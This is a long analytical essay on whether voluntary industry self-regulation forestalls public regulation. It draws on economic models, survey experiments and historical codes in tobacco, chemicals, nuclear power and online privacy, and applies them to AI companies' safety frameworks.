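Campaigners can put pressure on a company directly instead of going through a legislature. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that can regulate itself at any moment, an activist who can start and call off a costly boycott, and a regulator who can impose a rule. The paper finds that without an active regulator, the company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott, which is good for activists and bad for the company. When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to forestall a public rule, and the possibility of boycotts then helps the company and harms the activists.

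The second result seems counterintuitive. It probably occurs because a regulator who expects a boycott to change the company's behavior has a reason to wait, and meanwhile activists spend resources on a fight that a rule would have made unnecessary. The possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs, but it also causes delay. Metzinger included delay in his definition of ethics washing, but in this model it occurs without deception.

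In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), Egorov and Harstad point to Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell, which planned to sink an old oil storage tank in the Atlantic. Governments supported the plan, but drivers could easily buy petrol elsewhere, and sales at Shell's German stations fell by 40% at one point. A boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula had little success for more than a decade, until regulators in many countries intervened. Egorov and Harstad attribute the difference to Nestlé's dominant position in its markets.

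Advanced AI has features of both cases. A person can switch chatbots in minutes, but only a few companies make the most capable models, and a business that has built its software around one of them can't switch as easily. If AI companies earn more from these businesses than from individual users, the theory suggests that regulators will settle most disputes. The theory also shares the forestalling model's most important assumption, that a company's self-regulation is permanent.

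When a whole industry must act to forestall a law, each company would prefer that the others act. In the simplified example, the law requires 100 regardless of what companies have already done, so a company whose refusal would set off the campaign does better to cooperate, paying 24.5 rather than 50. Refusing is more attractive in the full model because the other companies' binding cuts have already met part of the public's demand. The law that follows therefore adds less than it otherwise would, and the company that refused has spent nothing in the meantime. If its rivals have all adopted the level that is best for the industry as a whole, each company gains by holding back.

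When the required effort is small enough, a company deciding alone would rather do its share than trigger a law. In other cases, companies could forestall a law by agreement but will fail to do so if each decides alone. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let companies coordinate their voluntary standards. That advice depends on the finding that the public doesn't lose. If companies can weaken their promises later, coordination could help them forestall laws at the public's expense.

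Free riding may be a worse problem for catastrophic AI risk than for pollution. A factory that halves its emissions makes the air somewhat cleaner even if its neighbours do nothing, but one AI developer's safeguards do little to protect people from another developer's model. If public safety depends on the least careful developer, a single company that adopts x = 49 gives the public little reason to call off its campaign. Consistent with this, voluntary efforts reduced demand for laws most when every company in an industry took part, according to experiments on environmental programs in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). A company that expects rivals to hold back has good reason to promise less, whether it cares about safety or only about avoiding a law. This would help explain why Anthropic separates the plans it will carry out alone from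 its recommendations for the whole industry.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A company can forestall regulation by giving people part of what they want. A promise can also work by changing what officials believe about the company, but only if they have some reason to believe it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Every AI company would like officials to think it is careful, so officials learn little when one says that it is. Lobbyists often face this difficulty, and Lyon and Maxwell's *Astroturf* models lobbying as passing on information that nobody can verify. Most value statements have the same weakness, because a careless company can publish the same principles as a careful one.

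A costly signal is an act that informs others about a company because a less careful company would find it too expensive to copy. A promise separates the two kinds of company only if

cost to the careful company < value of the influence it earns < cost to the careless company.

Suppose a credible promise earns a company influence worth 50, and keeping it costs a careful company 20 and a careless one 80. The careful company gains 30 by promising and the careless one would lose 30, so only the careful company promises, and officials can treat the promise as evidence of care. The costs might differ in this way for a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models that reach a danger threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. A company that prepares its safeguards early will seldom have to stop, while one that neglects them may have to stop often.

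The difference between the two costs matters more than their size. Both companies would make the promise if it cost each of them 40, and neither would if it cost each of them 60. An expensive safety measure is therefore weak evidence of a company's character unless a careless rival would have found it harder to adopt. This makes OpenAI's heavy spending on monitoring harder to interpret, because a richer company may be able to afford it more easily than a more careful one.

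Officials can also make a promise useless for telling careful companies from careless ones by rewarding it too well. If influence were worth 100, even the careless company would gain 20 by making the promise and keeping it. So promises may reveal least about companies' characters when the companies have the most at stake in the laws under discussion, though in this case the careless company would at least have to behave well.

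The failure of separation does more damage if the careless company can leave early. Suppose it can make the promise, gain influence and drop the promise after paying 25. It then gains 25 overall, so both companies promise and officials cannot tell them apart. Officials who realize this should discount every such promise, including the careful company's.

A penalty of more than 25 for dropping the promise would restore the separation by raising the careless company's total cost above 50. Officials could also restore it by withholding their trust until a careless company would have paid more than 50 of its 80. Years of costly conduct, which some AI companies can partly demonstrate, should therefore persuade officials more than an announcement. Both remedies are difficult to apply to today's safety frameworks, because companies usually face no fine for amending them and legislators often want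 advice on a bill within months.

Even a perfect signal may not change what the company does. The careful company's cost may be only 20 because it would have taken most of the precautions anyway, in which case officials learn about its character from a promise that does little to constrain it. In the forestalling example, by contrast, the company adopts safeguards purely to avoid a law, so its conduct changes, but officials learn nothing about how much it cares. Evidence that officials were right to trust a company is therefore different from evidence that its promise made anyone safer.

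Companies can also signal how expensive a rule would be. Lyon's example is DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required producers to halve their output by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. In June 1990, governments amended the treaty to end production by 2000. Lyon argues that DuPont's action showed regulators that substitutes were affordable, more credibly than lobbying could have. DuPont led the development of those substitutes and stood to profit from the change. Lyon thinks the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition, but he warns that officials who favour a particular company could use such information to write a worse rule.

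The forestalling model assumes that all companies are identical and that none would benefit from a stricter law, so it cannot represent a company like DuPont. AI companies differ, and some support legislation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) offers one possible reason. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, a specialist adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Suitable minimum safety standards can leave both better off than no regulation would, because the law commits each to a level of safety that the other could not otherwise rely on.

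A weak standard that covers only the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard. The developer knows that the specialist will have to meet the legal minimum anyway, so it spends less on safety, and the specialist then does only what the law requires. In one numerical example with three uses, this lowered the final level of safety in two. In many cases the developer was still better off, which gives makers of general-purpose models a reason to prefer rules that apply only to the businesses using them.

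## Measured effects on public demand and access to officials

In the forestalling model, people press less hard for a law when they see companies acting voluntarily. Malhotra and colleagues tested this on three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Even modest voluntary programmes reduced support for strict laws in all three groups. But the effect was small or absent unless nearly the whole industry took part, which makes it hard for a single company to hold off a law with its own promise.

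### Promises and support for a law

Each person in the experiments considered two to four of six proposed laws. For each law, they first read a description with an argument on each side and said whether the government should adopt it. One law would have banned the sale of bluefin tuna, and another would have required every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. The others would have banned genetically modified food, plastic food packaging, a class of insecticides that critics blame for killing bees, and wind turbines where birds might be at risk.

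The person then read a scenario in which companies took a voluntary step, and answered again. A second scenario described the same step but changed the number of companies taking it. Malhotra and colleagues measured support on a seven-point scale and rescaled it to 0–100, so a one-point change on the original scale equals about 17 points on the new one.

In most of the experiments, either all the companies in an industry took part or only half did. The step they took was either substantial or modest. For example, tuna companies would stay out of either 40% or 20% of the waters where bluefin live, and car makers would reach either 50 or 40 miles per gallon. Some of the modest steps went little further than existing requirements. Federal rules already called for new cars and light trucks to average about 38 or 39 miles per gallon by 2020. The insecticides already had to carry safety instructions,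 and in the modest version their makers would only add free training for farmers.

The activists were 2,374 supporters of Audubon, a bird conservation organization, surveyed in late 2013, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition on climate change, surveyed in early 2014. The officials were 923 people in federal, state and local government, surveyed in 2015. The table shows the average drop in support for the law, in points out of 100. It gives ranges because each person considered three laws, and the effect varied a little between the first, second and third.

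| Group | Whole industry, substantial step | Whole industry, modest step | Half the industry, either step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | 20–21 | 13–16 | 1–3 |
| Petition signers | 17–19 | 10–13 | About 0 |
| Government officials | 11–12 | 7–10 | 2 or less |

Malhotra and colleagues also surveyed 1,708 US adults, weighted to resemble the population. Their support for the laws fell too, and it fell further when the whole industry took part, but they reacted about equally to modest and substantial steps. Experiments in 2018 found the same pattern among about 2,000 adults asked about the insecticides and another 2,000 asked about tuna. In those experiments, the programmes had nearly the same effect on people who had not given an opinion beforehand, which ruled out a possible flaw in the method.

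The voters' indifference to the size of the step fits poorly with the forestalling model, in which the size matters. If voters can't tell a large step from a small one, a company that cares only about public opinion has little reason to take the large one. Voters may have missed the difference because each of them saw only one size of step for any given law, and few people know whether 20% of the tuna's waters is a lot. The activists, who probably knew more, did give extra credit for the substantial steps.

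In October 2016, Malhotra and colleagues surveyed another 608 officials and varied the share of participating companies in finer steps. In the first scenario each official read, support for the law was lower than with no programme by 4 points when 50% of companies took part, 2 points at 55%, 4 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 14 points at 100%. More than two-fifths of the full effect came from the last 5% of companies joining. The officials apparently saw even a few holdouts as a reason to legislate, which is sensible because a law can bind companies that refuse to volunteer.

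In a 2017 version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that the programmes had an effect "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the published article, they say instead that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. The softer wording fits the data better. Many people read the half-industry scenario straight after the whole-industry one, which must have made the smaller programme look poor by comparison. When people had read no other scenario, a programme covering half the industry lowered support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon supporters, about 4 among officials and about 3 among petition signers. A partial programme may therefore have some effect when people have no fuller one to compare it with.

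All these figures measure responses to hypothetical scenarios. Respondents had to assume that the companies did what they had promised, and no critic in the scenarios called the programme inadequate. Response rates among officials were also low, at 9% in 2015 and 6% in 2016. About three-quarters of the 2015 respondents worked in local government and only about 100 at the federal level, though the effects did not differ much between levels.

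### When a promise raises support for a law

A company's promise could also increase public support for regulation. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, examined practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, which some companies had adopted and a legislature might require. They tested whether people would conclude from a company's action that the private sector was handling the problem, or would instead realize that there was a problem to regulate. In two studies, they found that an announced change in corporate practice can increase support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on a person's political orientation.

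The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what companies had volunteered, such as requiring 60 miles per gallon when car makers had promised 40 or 50. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make companies' own practice compulsory, which in the car example would mean requiring the promised 50. A voluntary step can make a law requiring that step look affordable and a stricter law look unnecessary, and the same person could reasonably draw both conclusions.

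Prior knowledge probably matters too. Malhotra and colleagues began by describing the problem and the arguments about it, so the voluntary programme could not have alerted anyone to it. Outside an experiment, a company's announcement may be how many people first hear of an issue. The results for partial participation suggest that an announcement from one company would do little to reassure them, so it could more easily increase their concern.

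Political orientation affects how people respond, so averages can mislead. An announcement might raise support among people who usually distrust regulation, because it shows that a business can tolerate the rule, but have little effect on people who already wanted the rule. That is only one possible explanation, though Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public. They also mention research on a risk for the companies. Regulators can choose how strictly to enforce a rule, and may demand more from companies that have shown they care about the environment.

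For AI, this would mean that safety frameworks increase support for laws like California's SB 53, which builds on what the companies already do, and reduce support for laws that would go much further. This pattern would fit the hypothesis that commitments both constrain companies and give them credibility. Researchers could test for it in an experiment by describing a company's framework to participants and then asking whether they support each kind of law.

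### Reputation and access to officials

A promise can help a company by making officials more willing to listen, even if it changes no one's opinion of a law. Werner (2015), in *Gaining Access by Doing Good*, studied 11 years of data on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He compared the companies' reputations for social responsibility with their testimony to Congress and found that those with better reputations had more access. Werner argues that policymakers use reputation as a shortcut when choosing which companies to hear. The strength of the link also depended on how politically active a company already was and on the policymakers' party.

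British companies show much the same pattern. In *In Good Company?*, Kollman and Favotto counted how often companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large firms listed in London, met ministry officials or gave invited testimony to parliamentary committees between 2010 and 2017. Companies with better ratings for their environmental, social and governance record had more access, although the effect of reputation differed between the ministries and Parliament.

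These correlations could have other explanations. A company with a skilled public affairs department, for example, may be good at both earning high ratings and getting meetings. Both studies also measure a company's overall reputation, and a safety framework would be only one contribution to that. Finally, a company that testifies does not necessarily get the law it wants.

Boycotts make a better test because they damage a company's reputation at a known time. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, searched six large US newspapers from 1990 to 2007 and found 203 activist boycotts of listed companies with adequate financial records. They paired each company with another in the same industry that was similar in size and public standing but had not faced the boycott, then compared how the two changed from the quarter before the boycott to the quarter after. A recession or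 an election should have affected both companies, so the boycott was the likely cause of any difference in how they changed.

McDonnell and Werner looked first at money from political action committees, the funds through which companies' managers and shareholders contribute to candidates. After a boycott, companies' committees gave less, and politicians returned a larger share of what they received. Their published article, *Blacklisted Businesses* (2016), also found that boycotted companies made fewer invited appearances before Congress and won less government business.

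McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that the amount candidates refunded almost doubled, and that contracts fell by the equivalent of about $167 million in one quarter. The doubling is probably less dramatic than it sounds, because candidates rarely like to give money back, so the starting level must have been low. The refunds came mainly from Democrats. Boycotts did more damage when they drew more press coverage or concerned an issue the public thought urgent.

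McDonnell and Werner think that politicians were protecting their own reputations. *When A Political Sinner Does A Good Deed* (2026) calls this concern "stigma anxiety" and examines when companies that have lost access can use good works to regain it. McDonnell and Werner quote a congressman who, before deciding whether to accept a company's support, looked at whether it had accepted responsibility and taken real steps to correct its mistake. A new safety commitment after an accident is an obvious way to meet that standard, provided officials believe the steps are real.

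But politicians who avoid a company in public may still deal with it in private. In *Q&A*, an interview by Brooks, Werner said that boycotted companies turned more to lobbying, which at the time they had to disclose only twice a year and in very general terms. Their chief executives also gave more of their own money to candidates as the companies' committees gave less. The fall in testimony and donations therefore overstates how much influence the companies lost, because they kept some of it in less visible ways. Studies of public testimony could likewise overstate the advantage of companies with good reputations if their rivals are getting private meetings.

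### How far the results carry over to AI

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' commitments change support for AI laws. The environmental experiments are the closest substitute, but AI differs from the industries in those experiments in several important ways.

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so they could agree on a common promise far more easily than every food manufacturer in the United States could. But each refusal would also matter more, since one holdout among five companies reduces participation to 80%. At that level, the officials' answers imply that support for a law would fall by between 4 and 8 points, compared with 14 if every company joined. This estimate is rough because people would surely care which company had refused as well as how many had. Officials might also count foreign developers as holdouts, and no American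 pledge would cover them.

Most voters also never see a participation figure. They may hear that "AI companies" have made safety promises and assume that all of them have, so an incomplete pledge could affect them nearly as much as a complete one. Or they may hear about one company's policy and think it concerns only that company. An experiment on AI should therefore measure what people believe about participation before giving them any information.

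Compliance is harder to judge as well. Respondents had to imagine that tuna fleets stayed out of the protected waters, whereas people reading about an AI company's safeguards can doubt that they work or that the company will keep them. That doubt should weaken the effect. On the other hand, voters in the experiments did not distinguish between modest and substantial steps even when the difference was a simple number, so they are unlikely to notice a change in how Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research. Specialist campaigners would notice, and they can tell journalists and legislators. If weak promises fail to forestall AI laws, these campaigners will probably be the reason.

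AI companies also face a public that is already worried about AI, according to polls. Worried people may disagree about what law they want, but campaigners for stricter rules probably start with a good deal of public sympathy.

Reassurance can affect even people who are already worried. In the environmental experiments, the Audubon supporters and petition signers had shown their concern by joining, donating or signing, yet their support for laws fell by more than the officials' did. This may be partly because their support started higher and so had further to fall. A person whose support drops from 90 to 70 still wants the law but may be less inclined to campaign for it. So a promise could weaken the pressure on legislators while polls continued to show a majority in favour of regulation.

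Werner's explanation of access may apply less well to AI because it depends on policymakers having many companies to choose from, and they have few on AI. Officials who want to know what the most capable models can do may have to consult OpenAI whether or not they admire its conduct. Reputation may then have less effect on who gets a meeting, and more on whose account of the risks officials believe and whose draft they are willing to work from. Counting meetings and hearings would not measure this influence.

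Together, these studies also suggest that AI companies have conflicting incentives. A promise lowers demand for a law most when every rival makes it too. But if officials use reputation to choose between companies, a promise that every rival has made gives them no reason to prefer one company to another. A company that wants fewer rules should therefore want its safeguards to spread across the industry, or at least appear to. One that wants the most access to the officials drafting the rules should prefer to stay visibly ahead of its competitors, even though officials will then be reminded that the others have promised less.

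## What voluntary codes did in earlier industries

Survey experiments measure how people react to a promise within minutes of reading it, but an industry may keep or abandon a code over decades. Four American industries with records long enough to follow are tobacco, chemicals, nuclear power and online advertising. Companies in each adopted a voluntary code when they had reason to fear the public or the government. Only the nuclear code can credibly be said to have changed how companies behaved, and it was enforced by much more than a promise.

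Trade associations rarely police their own members. In a chapter for the US National Academies, Nash observed that they imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. A code is therefore partly a sign that an industry has a bad reputation.

### Tobacco

In December 1953, researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice caused tumours. The main cigarette makers hired a public relations firm, and on 4 January 1954 most of them published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also said they believed their products were not injurious, promised to cooperate with public health officials, and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee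 to fund studies of smoking and health.

The statement did not name any finding that would lead a company to change or withdraw a cigarette, and nobody outside the industry had the power to check whether the companies kept their word. Cigarette consumption per adult kept rising until 1963. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. She found that they had used the research committee and its successor to prolong a controversy that the science had largely settled.

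A more detailed code followed in 1964, after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, moved to require health warnings in advertisements. The cigarette companies agreed not to aim advertising at people under 21 or use models who looked younger than 25. They appointed a former governor of New Jersey to administer the code and gave him the power to fine a company up to $100,000. The code covered advertising but not the cigarettes themselves.

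In 1965, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred the FTC and the states for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements. The advertising code may have helped the companies get this law, but they also had skilled lobbyists and powerful allies from tobacco-growing states, so the code's contribution is hard to isolate. The code did not hold off further legislation for long. Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971, although the Food and Drug Administration gained authority over tobacco products only in 2009.

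Critics of technology companies cite the research committee more than any other part of this history. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies' funding of universities with that of the tobacco industry. They argue that in both industries the funding helped companies appear socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, affect which questions scientists chose to study, and find academics receptive to their views.

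The comparison with tobacco helps explain how funding can bias research without anyone falsifying a result, but it works less well for safety commitments. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while AI companies publish lists of the catastrophes their models might cause. A company that exaggerated the danger of its products would also mislead the public, but it would give its critics an argument for regulation. An AI company can also add safeguards and still sell its model, whereas a tobacco company could not have kept a serious promise about health without giving up most of its business, because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended.

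AI companies have more control over outside research on their products than tobacco companies did. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers without the industry's permission, but researchers who want to study an unreleased AI model need its developer to give them access.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The industry's polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation alone. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to join. According to *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), the program's purposes included building the industry's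 credibility as well as reducing accidents and pollution.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but did not require particular results. Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each set its own target, and a company could satisfy the wording by using less paper in its offices. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes the same approach to accidents. Managers had to assess the risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but did not have to reach any particular level of safety.

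Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but expelled none in the program's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

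Big plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size in a given sector would be expected to emit each year, and measured how far it departed from that figure:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox standardized the scores, averaged them across each company's plants, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

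Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others of their size and sector. After joining, they improved more slowly by that measure than non-members did. The gap was modest, at about a ninth of the typical spread in companies' yearly changes, but statistically significant.

King and Lenox interpreted this result cautiously. When they compared each company only with itself, which meant relying on companies that joined or left during the period, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them appear to pollute more at the start. The study is therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care made companies perform worse, but much better evidence that it did not make members improve faster than other companies.

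The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members of the program sped up less than non-members. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. The gap is smaller for individual plants, where the increases were about 13 and 6 points, so members' plants probably did speed up somewhat, though still by less than non-members' plants.

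They attribute the poor result to Responsible Care letting careless companies look like careful ones. A company with a bad record could join, do little of the work, and point to its membership after an accident. They also distinguish the environment from a "reputational" commons, the good name that chemical companies share. Fishermen who overfish lose their catch, but a chemical company suffers from its pollution only if people hear about it and blame the industry. A trade association can therefore help its members by changing what people believe, without reducing the pollution.

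King and Lenox measured routine emissions because serious accidents like Bhopal are too rare to use for comparing companies. Members could therefore have become better at preventing disasters without this showing up in the data. AI catastrophes would be rarer still, so a similar study of AI safety frameworks would also have to rely on an everyday measure, which might miss the danger people care most about.

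Responsible Care didn't prevent legislation. Congress had already created the emissions inventory in 1986, in response to Bhopal, and in 1990 it added accident-prevention duties to the Clean Air Act. The inventory also let researchers discover that the voluntary program was underperforming. King and Lenox warn that their study would have been almost impossible in many industries, where outsiders have no comparable data.

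The criticism seems to have had some effect. By 2002, the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reported that a federal government document had credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. A voluntary code can therefore get stronger, although this one did so only after thirteen years and a critical study.

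### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to raise its own standards, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. No statute required them to, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could already shut down any reactor.

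INPO inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes these evaluations as intrusive and performance-based. Operators help write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Its reports are confidential. If a plant does badly, INPO takes the matter to the company's board and increases the pressure, which has led to changes of leadership and can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, but it emerged from a review by senior executives with more authority.

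Insurance gives operators another reason to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a common fund when an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney writes that operators realized after Three Mile Island that they were in effect insuring one another. Devanney also argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's ratings also affect what members pay, so a poor inspection costs an operator money even if the public never hears about it.

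The government's role was probably just as important. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO. INPO seldom had to involve the NRC, but every operator knew that it could.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes an extraordinary transformation in how the nuclear industry ran its plants, and calls the success of self-regulation surprising. This is the best evidence that a voluntary body can constrain companies in a dangerous industry, though it is less conclusive than the emissions data from chemical plants because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected every nuclear plant in the United States, leaving no non-members to compare. Operators also had strong financial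 reasons to avoid another accident, and federal regulation changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so nobody can say with much confidence how safe the plants would have become without INPO.

In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight accused the NRC of favouring the industry and of leaving some high-priority safety problems open for nearly 20 years. If that was fair, INPO may have deserved more of the credit for the improvement, or the improvement may have been smaller than it looked. The accusation also points to the risk that a regulator relying on an industry's own inspectors will stop checking for itself and move towards regulatory capture.

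The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did not replace public law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chairman of the White House commission on the disaster suggested a similar body for the oil industry. Claims Journal reported that he wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

### Online privacy

The code closest to AI companies' frameworks came from internet advertisers. In 1998, an FTC survey found that 92% of commercial websites collected personal information and only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. In testimony that year, the FTC (1998) warned Congress that effective self-regulation had "yet to emerge". The agency asked for a law to protect children, which Congress passed that year, but gave the industry more time to protect adults. In July 1999, by a vote of 3 to 1, it again gave the industry more time in a report to Congress,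 *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999).

By 2000, its patience had run out. The agency's standard had four parts: tell people what information a site collects, give them a choice about its use, let them see and correct it, and keep it secure. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported what it found on a random sample of 335 busy websites and on 91 of the 100 busiest:

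| | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Carried out all four parts, at least partly | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed the seal of a program that monitors compliance | 8% | 45% |

Self-regulation had led many companies to publish privacy policies, so it would have looked successful by that count, but far fewer published adequate protections. The survey also relied largely on sites' own descriptions of their practices, so actual compliance could have been worse. The FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask for a general privacy law. According to Nextgov's *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000), Senator Fritz Hollings was already introducing a bill based on the agency's four principles.

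Companies that placed advertisements across many websites had the most to fear, because they tracked people who had often never heard of them. They formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) in 1999, and it published a code in July 2000. *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a note from that summer by the law firm WilmerHale, said the companies were seeking to avoid new federal regulation.

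The code contained substantive commitments. Members promised to require websites to tell visitors about the tracking and let them refuse it. They also promised not to use identifiable medical or financial data for profiling. An independent program would check compliance, and if none was available within six months, members would submit to audits and publish the results. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the code and noted that members accounted for more than 90% of the network advertising industry by revenue.

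The agency still asked for a law. It reasoned that a voluntary code could not bind the remaining 10%, new companies, or members that dropped out. Commissioner Orson Swindle disagreed. He had already called the May report "embarrassingly flawed" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*. In July he objected to burdening a whole industry because of a few companies that his colleagues could not identify, and asked why they would not give a promising code a chance. He also feared that calling for legislation would discourage other industries from regulating themselves.

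Congress did not pass the law, which left the industry to regulate itself under the code. By 2002, the NAI had two members, according to *Many Failures*, a history published by a privacy advocacy group (Gellman and Dixon, 2011). Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the promised audits. TRUSTe, which handled complaints, published less and less about them and stopped reporting on the NAI separately in 2006. When the FTC took up online advertising again in 2007 and 2008, companies rejoined and the NAI drafted new principles.

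Other privacy codes of the period ended similarly. The Privacy Leadership Initiative lasted about two years. BBBOnline had the most demanding program, with outside verification and a dispute procedure. It attracted several hundred companies and stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its strictness put companies off.

Their account is partisan, and they dispute the FTC's figure for how much of the industry the NAI covered. The dot-com crash, which closed or merged many internet companies, must also explain some of the lost members. But the crash does not explain the missing audits, or why companies rejoined when the regulator returned to the issue. Of the four cases, this one best fits the prediction that a credibility asset will lapse once the threat of law fades. It also contradicts the forestalling model's main assumption, that companies cannot reverse their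 voluntary commitments.

It is less certain that the code caused Congress to drop the issue. The Center for Digital Democracy, another advocacy group, argued in 2013 that industry's claims about self-regulation were the main reason Congress had failed to act. But Congress might not have passed a law even without those claims. A new administration took office in January 2001, and after the attacks of 11 September, Congress was more interested in surveillance than in limiting data collection. The code probably made it easier for Congress to do nothing, but Congress had other reasons too.

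The FTC could still act against a company that broke its own published privacy policy, since the company may be deceiving consumers, and it had already brought several cases on that basis. But it generally could not require a company to have a policy. This gives companies an incentive to promise little or vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to prove false.

### What separated the cases

The cases differ on four conditions that could make a code effective.

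| | Tobacco | Chemicals, to 1996 | Nuclear power | Online advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | None of the health promises | None, though a law required emissions reports | Teams from INPO, and federal inspectors | Promised, with no evidence of audits |
| Sanctions | Fines for advertising only | Expulsion, never used | Insurance costs, pressure on boards, referral to the NRC | Legal action over false claims, but members could leave |
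| Legal threat | Strong in 1964 | New laws in 1986 and 1990 | A permanent regulator | Strong in 2000, weak by 2002 |
| Shared exposure to one company's failure | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation and money | Slight |

Nuclear power met all four, so its success cannot show which of them mattered most. The failures are more informative. Chemical companies faced new laws and shared a damaged reputation, yet those that joined the industry's voluntary code did no better than those that didn't. A legal threat and a shared reputation therefore seem insufficient without inspection and sanctions. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) notes that shared exposure also invites free riding. Nuclear operators faced the same temptation but were subject to inspection.

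Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and asked which of those that committed to regulating themselves went on to improve their compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

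A threat used to extract a promise differs from a penalty for breaking one, so the finding about threats may not conflict with the nuclear case. A plant manager who commits under direct threat may want only to make the threat go away. INPO's members joined a body that could penalize them later, and the regulator mostly stayed in the background. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. Their finding about companies with poor compliance records is the most worrying for AI, because voluntary commitments appear to be least effective with careless companies, and a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

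AI companies plainly face a legal threat. Congress is considering rival bills, and California, New York and the European Union have already legislated. The privacy case suggests that this is the least durable of the four conditions, since interest in a federal privacy law faded within about two years.

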